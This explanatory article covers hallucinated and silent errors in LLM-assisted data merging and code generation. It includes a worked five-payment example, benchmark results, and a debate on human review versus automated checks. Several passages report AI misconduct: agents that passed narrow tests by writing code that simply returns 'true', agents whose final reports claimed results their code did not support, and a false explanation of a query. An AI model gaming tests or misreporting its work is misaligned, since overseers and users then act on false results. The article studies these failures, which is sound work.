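# Hallucinated errors in AI-assisted data merging and code generation, and whether people must check for them

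## What AI-assisted data merging is and what counts as a hallucinated error

Data merging, or data integration, combines records from two or more sources into one table. For example, a shop might merge its customer list with its payments, or a hospital might merge admissions with laboratory results. The work is slow because the sources rarely agree on column names, units or spellings. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models*, cite reports that data scientists spend up to 80% of their time preparing data. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work. They produce text, tables or computer code in reply to a written request.

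LLMs also make things up, which researchers call hallucination. An invented value in a merged table of 50,000 rows is harder to notice than an invented fact in a chat, because it looks like all the other values and probably nobody reads it. People disagree about whether someone must therefore check the result, partly because they lump different errors together. A hallucinated error is a value, link, software component or claim that a model produces without support in its input or in fact, and many wrong merges don't contain any.

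### Direct output and generated code

A model can merge two files by direct output, where the user supplies the tables and the model writes the new one as text, cell by cell. It can also use generated code, where it writes a program, typically in Python or the database language SQL, and a computer runs that program on the files. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classify published methods by this distinction in *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, a survey of data preparation with LLMs, and add a class for hybrids.

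When a model outputs merged data directly, it generates every cell as new text, even those it should simply copy. It can therefore drop a row, change a digit or fill a blank anywhere in the table, even after hundreds of correct rows. Its sums may also be wrong. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models synthetic bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts and asked for journal entries (the individual bookkeeping records) and a final balance sheet. They scored both the balance sheet the model wrote and one that ordinary ledger software computed from the model's entries. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were exactly right 6.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% for those computed from its entries. Three other models showed a similar gap, while GPT-5's totals agreed with its entries fairly well.

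Generated code removes the copying and adding errors. *ExpliCIT-QA* (2025), which describes a system for answering questions about images of tables, gives the rationale that the answer comes from a deterministic computation (one that gives the same result for the same input every time) instead of the model's guess. A program applies the same steps to row 50,000 as to row 1. The mistakes are now in the code itself, which may join on the wrong column, assume the wrong unit or call a software package that does not exist, and one wrong line can spoil every row.

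Zhou and colleagues consider direct output too expensive for large or frequently repeated tasks because the model has to process every value, whereas the program it writes costs little to run again. They also warn that if the model derives the program's validation rules from a dirty dataset, it may write the existing errors into the rules, and the program will then accept those errors.

A model that runs code can still invent results when it writes the final report. *DSAEval* (2026) evaluated data-science agents, which are models that work in steps, running code and using tools. It found final reports with results that the executed code did not support.

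Hybrid approaches combine the risks. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write the configuration for a merge, such as lists of matching columns and translations of category names, and left the heavy processing to conventional software. To match records, the model labelled a small selection of pairs, which were then used to train a conventional matching program. The labelling cost $4.95 across three projects, and they estimate that having the model judge every candidate pair would have cost about $466. But if the model invents a translation in one of these lists, the conventional software will apply the error thousands of times, even if the software itself works correctly.

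### The steps of a merge

Steiner and Bizer divide the work into four steps, which they tried on data about video games, companies and music.

**Schema matching** decides which columns of two tables mean the same thing. For example, one music database has a column called "imprint" that corresponds to "label" in the planned merged table. In another case, some files had only headers such as "Attribute_1", and the model distinguished company assets from revenue by the size of the numbers. A mistake at this step misplaces a whole column. A correct match can also be missed, which is harder to notice. Many systems shortlist candidate columns with a method that needs less computation, then have an LLM choose from the shortlist. Chen and colleagues point out that the LLM can't choose the correct column if it isn't on the shortlist.

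**Value normalisation** puts values into a common form, so that "PS4" and "PlayStation 4" become one platform and all dates follow one pattern. In the music data, one column gave an album's duration as "2000". The conventional software read this as minutes, although an album of 2,000 minutes is implausible and the unit was probably seconds. Cleaning at this stage may also include imputation, which Zhou and colleagues define as estimating plausible values for missing entries. Users sometimes want such estimates, but an invented value is a hallucinated error when nobody asked for estimates and it isn't labelled as one.

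**Record matching**, also called entity matching or record linkage, decides which rows refer to the same person, firm or thing. Two files of 10,000 rows each make 100 million possible pairs, so systems first discard the unlikely ones, and any true pair discarded at this stage is lost. Chen and colleagues write that matching by prompt can become unstable when ambiguous records differ only in fine detail. If record A matches B, and B is wrongly matched to C, all three may be merged into one entity. Steiner and Bizer had to split groups that held more records than there were source files.

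**Data fusion** chooses one value where matched records disagree, for instance by majority vote, by taking the median or by trusting the better source. To find out which rule worked best, Steiner and Bizer asked GPT-5.2 for the correct values of some well-known entities. This worked poorly for companies because the files described an earlier year and the model supplied current headquarters and revenue, which can be accurate today but wrong for the table.

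Their pipeline runs its steps in order without going back, and each step uses the previous step's output. If an album's length is in the wrong unit, record matching therefore uses it as if it were correct.

### A merge of five payments

A customer file lists customers 101, 102, 103 and 104. A payment file has five rows. Customer 101 paid $40 and $60, customer 102 paid $25, and customer 103 paid $15, which the file records as 1,500 cents. The last row records $30 from customer 105, who is not in the customer file. The payments total $170.

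The merge should show what each customer has paid. It relies on a join, the operation that combines rows of two tables that share a key, here the customer number. The correct result assigns $140, shows 104 without a payment and reports $30 as unmatched, so that someone can find out who 105 is. Four wrong results are easy to produce:

| Merge | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | Reported as unmatched | Total assigned |
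|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $100 | $25 | $15 | no payment | $30 | $140 |
| (a) Cents read as dollars | $100 | $25 | $1,500 | no payment | $30 | $1,625 |
| (b) Only matched rows kept | $100 | $25 | $15 | row missing | nothing | $140 |
| (c) Contact table duplicates 101 | $200 | $25 | $15 | no payment | $30 | $240 |
| (d) Payment of 105 given to 104 | $100 | $25 | $15 | $30 | nothing | $170 |

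In merge (a), the program or the model ignores the unit, as happened with the album. The $1,500 is easy to spot in a table this small, but it could go unnoticed in a file where some customers do pay $1,500.

Merge (b) comes from an inner join, which keeps only the rows with a match in both files. It drops customer 104 and the payment from 105. The total of $140 is correct, but a manager looking for customers who have not paid will find none. In *Fail Loudly*, a study of data-analysis agents, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) show an agent losing a year of data after an inner join that ran without an error message.

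For merge (c), suppose the program first adds contact details from a table that has two rows for customer 101, one with a telephone number and one with an email address. The join pairs each payment with both contact rows, so $100 becomes $200. Yan and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side but combined them without a pairing condition and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

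The error in merge (d) is the hardest to detect. The model assigns 105's payment to 104, perhaps because 105 looks like a typing error and 104 is the only customer without a payment. Every customer now appears to have paid, no money is left over, and the total matches the payment file exactly, so the table looks tidier than the correct one. Comparing totals would reveal the doubled payment in (c) but not this error.

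Tumpati and colleagues tested part of the *FinBalance* benchmark more closely and found that 52% of the journal entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. Firmer instructions about citing lowered the rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

### Ordinary, hallucinated and silent errors

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, offer a practical way to distinguish errors from hallucinations in generated code. A code error is a faulty implementation of a solvable task, using functions that exist. A code hallucination introduces an entity, property or claim that does not exist or cannot hold. The fault is a hallucination if even a perfect debugger could not repair the program while keeping the libraries, methods and facts it relies on.

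If a program for quicksort, a standard sorting method, has a boundary off by one, the error is ordinary because moving the boundary makes the program work. A program that imports *torchtext.secure_tokenizers* contains a hallucinated error, because no such module exists. Debugging can't fix the import, so someone has to replace it with something real. The same is true of a program that claims to carry out the "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring", a method that nobody has discovered.

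Dasu and colleagues devised the test for code, but it also works reasonably well for data. A debugger can repair merge (a) by dividing by 100, merge (b) by changing the join type and merge (c) by removing the duplicate contact row. These are ordinary errors. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, classifies such errors as "correct intent, wrong code", and its examples include merging the right tables with the wrong key or join type. Merge (d) is different if the model supplied the link itself. Nothing in either file connects 105 with 104, and the only repair is to remove the link.

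The line between ordinary errors and hallucinations is not always sharp. When a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose, Dasu and colleagues count it as an error if the function could meet the requirement on some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. In the payment example, a clumsy rule that pairs each unknown number with the nearest known one could also produce table (d), and that would be an ordinary error. The distinction depends on how the error arose, which a user who sees only the finished table often cannot tell.

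Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. In *PBE Meets LLM* (2025), a model had to write a program from a few sample rows in which the second column ran 1, 2, 3. The program treated that column as a position in a list. On data without a continuous sequence, it stopped with an index error instead of producing a wrong table. The system in *ExpliCIT-QA* returns such error messages to the model, allows up to three attempts, and takes its answer from the first version that runs without an exception (an error that interrupts the program).

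That procedure does not catch a silent error, which is a wrong result delivered in normal form, with no error message or warning. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, adopts much the same criterion from earlier work on tool failures: the output fits the schema, meaning the expected columns and types, but is wrong and raises no exception. According to *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), such failures "look like normal completions". Its examples include a database query that runs without an error but groups by the wrong key, and an explanation that trial accounts were left out of a count when the query had included them. The explanation is a hallucinated claim as well as a silent error.

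*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) defines silent failure more broadly, as any incident where an error signal, such as a warning in a log that nobody opens, existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in usable form. Counts based on this definition can't be compared with counts based on the narrower one.

All four wrong merges are silent, and only (d) is hallucinated. A hallucinated error can also be visible, since a program that imports an invented module will normally stop at once. Dasu and colleagues sort code hallucinations by the stage at which programming tools would catch them. A syntactic hallucination is not valid code. A semantic one is valid code but installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. A factual one runs, and only a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation is false.

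### Why a model fills gaps

The best-known explanation for hallucinations is statistical. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace them to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. The standard example is birthdays, since knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

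Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance, so developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

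The birthday argument probably does not apply well to merging, since the customer numbers are in the input and the model need not recall them. Kalai and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. Giving customer 105's money to customer 104 is an intrinsic hallucination. The scoring argument fits this error better, because the empty cell beside 104 resembles a question left blank, and training has discouraged models from leaving blanks.

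*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two further explanations. One is a proof that no LLM can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, though we can infer little from it about any particular merge. The other is that training on human ratings rewards models for agreeing with people, because people like agreement. It also cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

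### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers mostly grade matching with three numbers. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right. Recall is the share of true matches that the system finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same measures work for any detection task. Dasu and colleagues used a model as a judge to label hallucinations and compared its labels with human labels on 138 responses. The humans marked 45 responses as hallucinations, the judge marked 47, and both marked 42 of the same responses. Precision is therefore 42/47, or 0.89, recall is 42/45, or 0.93, and F1 is 0.91.

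F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. Steiner and Bizer tried a simple program that matched columns by comparing their names. It was rarely wrong but missed most of the true matches, and its average F1 was 0.32. A matcher with perfect precision and a recall of 0.19 would get the same score, though the ordinary average of its precision and recall would be about 0.60.

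The payment example has four true links between a payment and a customer. Merge (d) credits a customer with someone else's money but still scores respectably. It proposes five links, of which four are right, so its precision is 0.80, its recall 1.0 and its F1 0.89. The other three wrong merges read cents as dollars, drop a customer or count a payment twice. Each gets an F1 of 1.0 for record matching because all four links are intact.

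## Three views on whether a person must check the result

Merge (d) credits one customer with a stranger's $30, yet the finished table looks correct. People disagree about whether somebody must check such a table before anyone relies on it. Some hold that a person must check any output with real consequences. Others think automatic checks can replace reading the output line by line, as long as people write the specifications and handle the exceptions. A third group argues for parity. They hold AI output to the same standard as human work and conclude that routine checking adds little where models make no more errors than people. Most of this debate concerns program code and business documents, so the arguments must be adapted somewhat to apply to merged tables.

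### A person must check consequential output

Advocates of human review argue that models make serious errors that look like correct output, so nothing prompts anyone to investigate. Recognising these errors also requires knowing what the work is for, and the person who asked for it usually knows this better than any program. They conclude that someone with that knowledge should check the output before anyone acts on it. In the payment example, a clerk may remember that customer 105 opened an account last week, which a program can't recover from the files because neither contains it.

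Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) come close to this position in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They had 19 models make long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields, and even the strongest models damaged about a quarter of the content on average. They advise that users "still need to closely monitor LLM systems as they operate". They also warn against generalising from one field to another, because most models handled Python code almost without loss but did much worse on other documents.

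Their experiment gives less support to the claim that only an informed person can recognise the errors, because software found them. The model made each edit and then reversed it, and a program compared the result with the original document. An ordinary merge has no such original, but a program can evidently find many errors when it has something to compare the output with.

Laban and colleagues also point out that people who delegate work may lack the expertise or time to review it. This complicates the case for human review, because the people who most need a check may be the least able to do one. For example, someone who asks a model to merge two databases because she can't write SQL will have trouble finding errors in the SQL it produces.

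Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, asks how skipping code review could be sensible when LLMs are prone to "inhuman mistakes". Reviewers who have learned where their colleagues usually make mistakes may look in the wrong places when a model wrote the code.

Some survey evidence suggests that AI errors look plausible. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a study by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs. Technology leaders rated AI code higher than their own staff's code at the review stage. But once running, the AI code produced nearly twice as many critical problems as human code that a colleague had reviewed. Most teams said they often release AI code without checking it line by line, so the survey doesn't show how many of these problems careful reading would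 have caught.

### Built-in checks can replace line-by-line review

Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Microsoft stresses that the experiment involved little human intervention between steps, and argues that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. In a verification loop, the system checks the output, returns it for repair if it fails, and then accepts it, refuses it or passes it to a person. Microsoft gives no figures for how much these measures help. It lists human oversight among them, so it isn't claiming that people can leave the process.

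The argument for built-in checks depends on people being able to state in advance what a correct result looks like, and on software then testing every result against that statement more reliably than a reader would. For example, a program could require every payment to keep the customer number it had in the payment file. That rule would reject merge (d). The program couldn't identify customer 105, so it would pass the payment to a person. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and a rule that only compares totals sounds equally sensible but would accept merge (d).

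Gabriela Moreira takes a moderate position in TechRadar's *'Whatever you try to fix breaks things even more'*. She heads Quint, a verification company, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Moreira says that oversight is "definitely needed" and that the open question is which kind. Good tests, or another verification harness she trusts, let her accept a model's work with less risk. She is more cautious about systems that are hard to test, such as those that run many processes at once. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, is probably the strongest tool she knows of, but she considers it infeasible to verify all code this way.

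Other practitioners would go further and have machines determine correctness. Thoughtworks' *Where does the rigor go?* quotes an engineer at a large technology company: "I do not want a human being to determine correctness." The consultancy lists four purposes of code review: teaching junior staff, keeping the code consistent, establishing correctness and building trust between colleagues. Of these, the engineers it spoke to were most willing to hand correctness to machines.

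The most radical version comes from StrongDM, which sells access-management and security software. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there whose rules forbid people to write or review code. People supply specifications and scenarios, which are descriptions of how a customer would use the product, and agents revise the code until it does well on them. Early on, agents passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true", so the team now often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase. The team measures success as "satisfaction", the share of trial runs that would probably satisfy the user.

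McCarthy reports no failure rates. Satisfaction also seems a risky measure for merged data, because a manager might well be more satisfied with merge (d) than with the correct table.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar experiment at OpenAI, in which a small team had Codex, the company's coding agent, write about a million lines of code for an internal product in five months. Engineers could review the changes but didn't have to. They set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validated outcomes. The agents were meant to consult a person only when a task required judgement.

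Lopopolo warns against assuming that this would work elsewhere without similar investment. He also defends the team's light controls by arguing that agents produce far more than people can attend to, so errors are easy to correct but waiting holds up a lot of work. Errors in merged data are often harder to correct than faulty code, which a company can replace in an afternoon. For example, a company can't easily take back 3,000 wrong invoices.

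Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that if similar models write and judge the code, they may share blind spots and miss the same faults. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a vendor's test of its own business agent, provides a little evidence for this. A small, separately trained model helped the agent rescue six failing spreadsheet tasks. When the model that had edited the spreadsheets did the checking, the number fell to two. These numbers are very small, but they fit the objection. A plain comparison of customer numbers largely avoids the problem, unless a model wrote the comparison and made the same mistake there.

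### AI output should meet the human standard

At a 2024 conference, a company presented an AI tool that audited due diligence documents, which a buyer examines before a deal. The tool was 90% accurate, but the business stakeholders were reluctant to approve it. Elmore, who was in the audience, asked how accurate their human auditors were.

McNeilly, in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, turns this question into a general standard. He argues that we should compare AI with the "Best Available Human Option" in the specific situation instead of with perfection. Applied to checking, the argument would run roughly as follows:

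1. An organisation should judge a model's work by the standard it applies to people doing the same task.
2. On this task, the model makes no more errors than people do.
3. The model's errors are no more harmful and no harder to notice.
4. The organisation doesn't routinely check people's work on this task, because checking would cost more than it saves.
5. The organisation therefore has no reason to check the model's work routinely.

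For data merging, the best support for premise 2 comes from Steiner and Bizer, who claim that the merges GPT-5.2 configured gave "similar results" to those people configured. They suggest that practitioners could still review the model's decisions "at critical points", and don't conclude that checking can stop. The people in their comparison were graduate students on a data integration course, who may not have been the best people available. The datasets were public, so GPT-5.2 may have encountered them in training, and the tests of data fusion covered only 15 to 23 entities per project.

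Premise 3 is harder to defend. Business Today (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as suspecting that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". Even if he was right about the rate, surprising errors may do more damage. Suppose a clerk and a model each mishandle two payments in every hundred. If the clerk leaves both unassigned and the model credits both to the wrong customers, the model does more damage at the same error rate.

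The volume of code also matters. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites Anthropic's figure that its typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the error rate per line stayed the same, there would be about eight times as many errors per day.

Premise 4 fails wherever people check each other's work. Programmers commonly review their colleagues' code, so code from a model that is as good as a programmer would still warrant the same review.

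Some people reject premise 1 as well. *It's easier to forgive a human than a robot*, a post from the software company 37signals, suggests that a customer-service robot might need an error rate of 0.01% to beat a person who is wrong 1% of the time. This could be prejudice on the customers' part, but a firm that loses customers over it still loses money, and can reasonably take that into account.

### What the views share

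Nobody here claims that models are free of errors or proposes removing people altogether. McNeilly grants that AI is not perfect, and McCarthy's team still decides what the software should do. Laban and colleagues advise monitoring models closely, but they don't demand that somebody read every cell.

Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, has moved from one camp towards another. Two years earlier he advised programmers to review every line that a model generated. He now thinks that every change needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to release it, but that this person need not read all the code. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's experiment, likewise recommends directing human input to where it matters most. (A harness is the ordinary software that runs an agent's tool calls and can check or block them.)

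Osmani also says that how quickly a team stops reading should depend on how much effort it takes to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. This is compatible with all three positions, which differ in what they assume about the errors and about the people and programs looking for them.

### Four questions that divide them

| Question | A person must check | Built-in checks can replace reading | AI should meet the human standard |
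|---|---|---|---|
| How often do errors occur? | Often enough to justify checking, given the harm | At a rate that the checks and the people handling exceptions can manage | No more often than in human work |
| Do errors show themselves? | Often not | They need not, if the checks expose them | At least as readily as human errors |
| Do machines catch them? | Not enough of the harmful ones | Nearly all of the harmful ones | Not essential |
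| Do people catch them at a bearable cost? | Yes | Yes for specifications and exceptions, but not for every line | Too few to justify routine checking |

How often errors occur matters most to the parity argument, which fails if models do worse than people. A low error rate doesn't refute the case for human review, because one wrong payment can be serious enough to justify a check. Error rates will also differ from task to task, so a low rate on video-game data is weak evidence of a low rate on hospital records.

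Osmani suspects that code that fails in operation often looks fine to the person reviewing the changes. If so, that weakens the case for quick human review as much as the case for blind trust. It matters less for a rule that compares every customer number, because that comparison doesn't depend on how plausible the table looks.

The case for built-in checks depends on whether machines catch these errors, and the available figures are modest. In Dastidar's test, the checking step caught about 20% of failing spreadsheet tasks and raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. Osmani cites an Anthropic analysis estimating that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website. In both cases, a company was assessing its own tools. But Anthropic's figure covers only bugs that had already reached users, so it measures what automated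 review adds to earlier checks, not what it would catch alone.

However bad the errors are, human review makes sense only if people can catch them with a reasonable amount of effort. Thoughtworks' *The code review is dead... long live the code review* gives the example of an agent that writes 500 lines in five seconds, which an engineer needs thirty minutes to review properly. With that much to review, people start approving changes after a superficial look. Moreira adds that people find it harder to review code they had no part in writing.

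Built-in checks also have drawbacks. Some of the practitioners Thoughtworks spoke to find specifications harder to review than code. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on the models. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and finds the approach much less interesting at that price.

People can find errors faster by checking only suspicious rows than by reading a whole table, but they miss the errors in the other rows. Suppose that a merged table of 50,000 rows has 50 wrong ones and that a person needs ten seconds to check each row. Reading the whole table takes about 139 hours. A reader who notices 80% of the wrong rows finds 40 errors, or about one every three and a half hours. Now suppose a program flags 500 suspicious rows, 30 of them wrong. If the reader notices the same share of these, they find 24 errors in 83 minutes, or about one every three and a half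 minutes, but they never check the 20 wrong rows that the program didn't flag.

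## How accurately models match and combine records

Error rates for merging vary widely between studies. Steiner and Bizer found GPT-5.2 about as accurate as graduate students when it configured merges of public data on games, companies and music. Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, tested models from 2024 on data like that in SAP's business software. The models missed many invoices that a payment had settled, and one got only 13% of the cells in a merged customer table right. These models were older than GPT-5.2, but the data were also messier, and the model that scored 13% had to write the whole table itself.

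### Merges that GPT-5.2 configured

For schema matching, Steiner and Bizer sent GPT-5.2 one request per file, containing the column names, example values, some of the most complete rows and a description of the planned table. The model and the students both found all 67 column correspondences. A conventional program that compared column contents averaged an F1 of only 0.19.

These files were fairly easy. Each was a single table with at most ten columns, and the method can't handle a column that has to be split or combined with another. Databases with many tables are harder. In *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (2026), one task was to map the 26 tables of MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to the 38 tables of OMOP, a standard format for health data. The method's first choice was right for 66% of the scored columns with an optional table step, and for 36% without it. On data from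 the accounting program QuickBooks, the same step lowered the score from 82% to 31%, although that task had only 17 scored columns. A configuration that works well for one merge may therefore do badly on another.

For value normalisation, GPT-5.2's translation lists covered 92% of about 124,000 category values, such as genres and industries, and the rest kept their original wording. Steiner and Bizer inspected the lists and found them meaningful, but they give no error rate, so the share of values translated correctly is unknown.

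They compared three ways of matching records. The students configured one set of matchers by hand. The other two sets used the same machine-learning software, trained either on pairs that the students had labelled as match or non-match or on pairs that GPT-5.2 had labelled. The scores are F1:

| Files matched | Students' configuration | Students' labels | GPT-5.2's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games: DBpedia and Metacritic | 0.930 | 0.826 | 0.849 |
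| Games: DBpedia and sales figures | 0.927 | 0.839 | 0.979 |
| Companies: DBpedia and Forbes | 0.857 | 0.954 | 0.939 |
| Companies: Forbes and FullContact | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.897 |
| Music: Discogs and MusicBrainz | 0.800 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Music: Last.fm and MusicBrainz | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.968 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.937 |

GPT-5.2's labels have the best average only because of the games sales file. Without it, the students' labels average 0.931 and the model's 0.929. Steiner and Bizer suspect that the students made labelling errors in that file, or that the automatic procedure picked more useful examples to label. The results suggest that the model labels about as well as the students, which is enough for the parity argument, but they don't show that it labels better.

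Data fusion was less accurate. The students' rules for choosing between conflicting values picked the right one 80.0% of the time. When software chose the rules by testing them against values the students had looked up, accuracy was 81.6%. It fell to 76.1% when GPT-5.2 supplied the test values from memory, and to 77.3% when the model could search the web. Most of the drop came from the company data, where the model's current figures didn't match the older files. Few of these errors would be hallucinated values, because the model only influenced which rule the software applied, and a wrong cell would usually still contain a value from one of the source files.

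For the complete merges, Steiner and Bizer compared the number of rows and the share of filled cells. The games table had 65,518 rows with the model's configuration and 65,794 with the students'. The company tables differed more, with 15.1% of the students' rows combining records from several sources, compared with 8.1% of the model's. Either the students merged companies that were distinct or the model left duplicates, and these measures don't show which. Errors can even improve the scores. Merge (d), which gave customer 105's payment to customer 104, would score better on filled cells than the correct table because it fills a blank.

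The model's configuration cost about $9 per project and took 1.9 hours of unattended computing. Steiner and Bizer estimate that the students needed at least 19 hours per project, assuming 30 seconds for each labelled pair. Web search accounted for $21 of the $27 total, though it raised fusion accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### Payments and invoices in company data

Bodensohn and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiments still show which features of company data cause problems for models.

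The typical SAP table in the study's sample had 46 columns and about 473,000 rows, and on average 43% of the cells were empty. Many column names were abbreviations, such as KUNNR for the customer number. When GPT-4o had to identify the kind of information in each column, its F1 score was 0.91 on a public collection of sports tables but 0.25 on SAP customer data. The score fell to 0.10 when the model had to choose among all 5,089 column types in the SAP system, and to 0.03 for columns that a customer company had added itself.

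The payment experiment is closer to the example of the five payments. The models received one payment and one invoice at a time and had to decide whether the payment settled the invoice. The test had 790 pairs that belonged together and 1,210 that didn't. In the clean version, the reference number, amount and customer name all agreed. Bodensohn and colleagues then added realistic errors, such as missing digits. Next they concentrated on cases where one payment covered several invoices or several payments covered one. Finally they spread each invoice over several tables, as SAP does. F1 fell at every stage:

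| Stage | Llama 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| With errors | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Several payments or invoices | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Several tables | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

These low scores reflect missed links rather than invented ones. At the third stage, recall fell while precision stayed close to 1.00 for every model. The models proposed matches conservatively, so staff would have had to find many missing matches by hand but would rarely have found money credited to the wrong invoice.

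Small differences in names reduced accuracy the most. Bodensohn and colleagues changed one field at a time in the clean data. Taking up to ten cents off the payment had little effect, but varying the customer's name, for example by writing "KL Technologies" for "Kim & Lee Technologies", cut GPT-4o's F1 from 0.97 to 0.57 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.96 to 0.14. The reference numbers still matched, and a clerk would probably have relied on them.

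### How errors pass between steps

Scores for single steps may not show how well a model performs a complete merge, where each step inherits earlier errors. To measure this effect, Bodensohn and colleagues had models merge two companies' customer databases by matching the columns, then deciding which customers appeared in both, and finally writing the merged rows. The researchers ran each step once with the model's own earlier output and once with correct input.

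With 100 customers, GPT-4o got 90% of the cells in the merged table right when its input was correct, but 70% when it worked from its own earlier results. GPT-4o-mini fell from 71% to 34%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost much less. Testing the last step alone would therefore have greatly overstated the accuracy of some models but been roughly right for others.

The models sometimes repaired earlier mistakes. During schema matching, some did not match the SAP column LAND1, which holds the country, to part of the other company's address column. When they were later given three sample rows from the SAP table, they copied the country from the address into LAND1. Ordinary software would have left the column empty because it applies only the column matches it receives.

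This flexibility is also risky because the model can replace correct earlier decisions as well as wrong ones. A reviewer who approved the column matches therefore can't assume that the final table follows them. Steiner and Bizer avoid this risk by having conventional software carry out the configuration, but their pipeline also can't repair earlier mistakes. They suggest sending later findings back to earlier steps. For example, a group with more records than there are source files probably contains a false match, so the system could relabel the pairs that led to it.

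Bodensohn and colleagues also tested models on doing the whole merge in a single reply. The accuracy of o1, an early reasoning model, was 64% with 50 customers, 63% with 100, 49% with 150 and 13% with 200. When the request listed the three steps, accuracy started higher, at 71%, but still fell to 23%. With 300 customers, the model returned a message that it couldn't fulfil the request.

### Records that have no true match

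A good matcher should leave a payment like customer 105's unmatched, but a test can check this only if some records have no match. For several tests in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) removed the true match for one record in five and counted how often each method linked those records to something else.

Dasanaike's own method, EnsembleLink, needs no labelled training examples. It uses small, freely available language models that run on the researcher's computer. For each record, it shortlists up to 60 candidates, half by similarity of meaning and half by shared sequences of letters. Four scoring methods then rank the shortlist. Because there are no labels to show which scoring methods are most reliable, EnsembleLink gives more weight to those that often agree with the majority.

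Dasanaike compared it with fastLink and Splink, two established programs that mainly compare spellings, and with fuzzylink, which has GPT-5.2 label pairs of records. Some of the test data came from MaDI-Bench, which Steiner and Bizer developed with a colleague. According to the University of Mannheim's *Mannheim Data Integration Benchmark (MaDI-Bench) released*, it covers companies, games, music, products and scientific papers, and provides correct answers for every merging step. Its makers can also generate harder versions, so that it doesn't become too easy as systems improve. The F1 scores for matching were:

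| Task | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters who had moved | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.967 | 0.974 |
| MaDI pairs | 0.860 | 0.915 | 0.784 | 0.815 |
| MaDI pairs, hard versions | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.648 | 0.663 |
| MaDI products, whole tables | 0.671 | 0.704 | 0.409 | 0.382 |
| Names in six languages, matched to English | 0.759 | 0.666 | 0.055 | 0.037 |

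In these results, GPT-5.2 had labelled pairs from the test data. When fuzzylink could learn only from separate data, as the other methods did, its score on whole product tables fell to 0.596. Dasanaike considers that the fairer comparison. But a company merging its own files could let the model label pairs from them, so the higher score is relevant in practice.

All four methods do about equally well on the voter records, where names and birth years usually agree, so a language model adds little. It improves matching a lot on product descriptions and foreign names, but many errors remain.

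The false links are more worrying. Among voters without a true match, EnsembleLink linked 6.5% to somebody else, compared with 1.0% for fuzzylink. In one of the product tables, EnsembleLink linked 73.3% of the products that had no counterpart, and fuzzylink linked 3.3%. Fuzzylink's false-link rate was higher for the names in six languages, where it linked 28.9% of those without a match.

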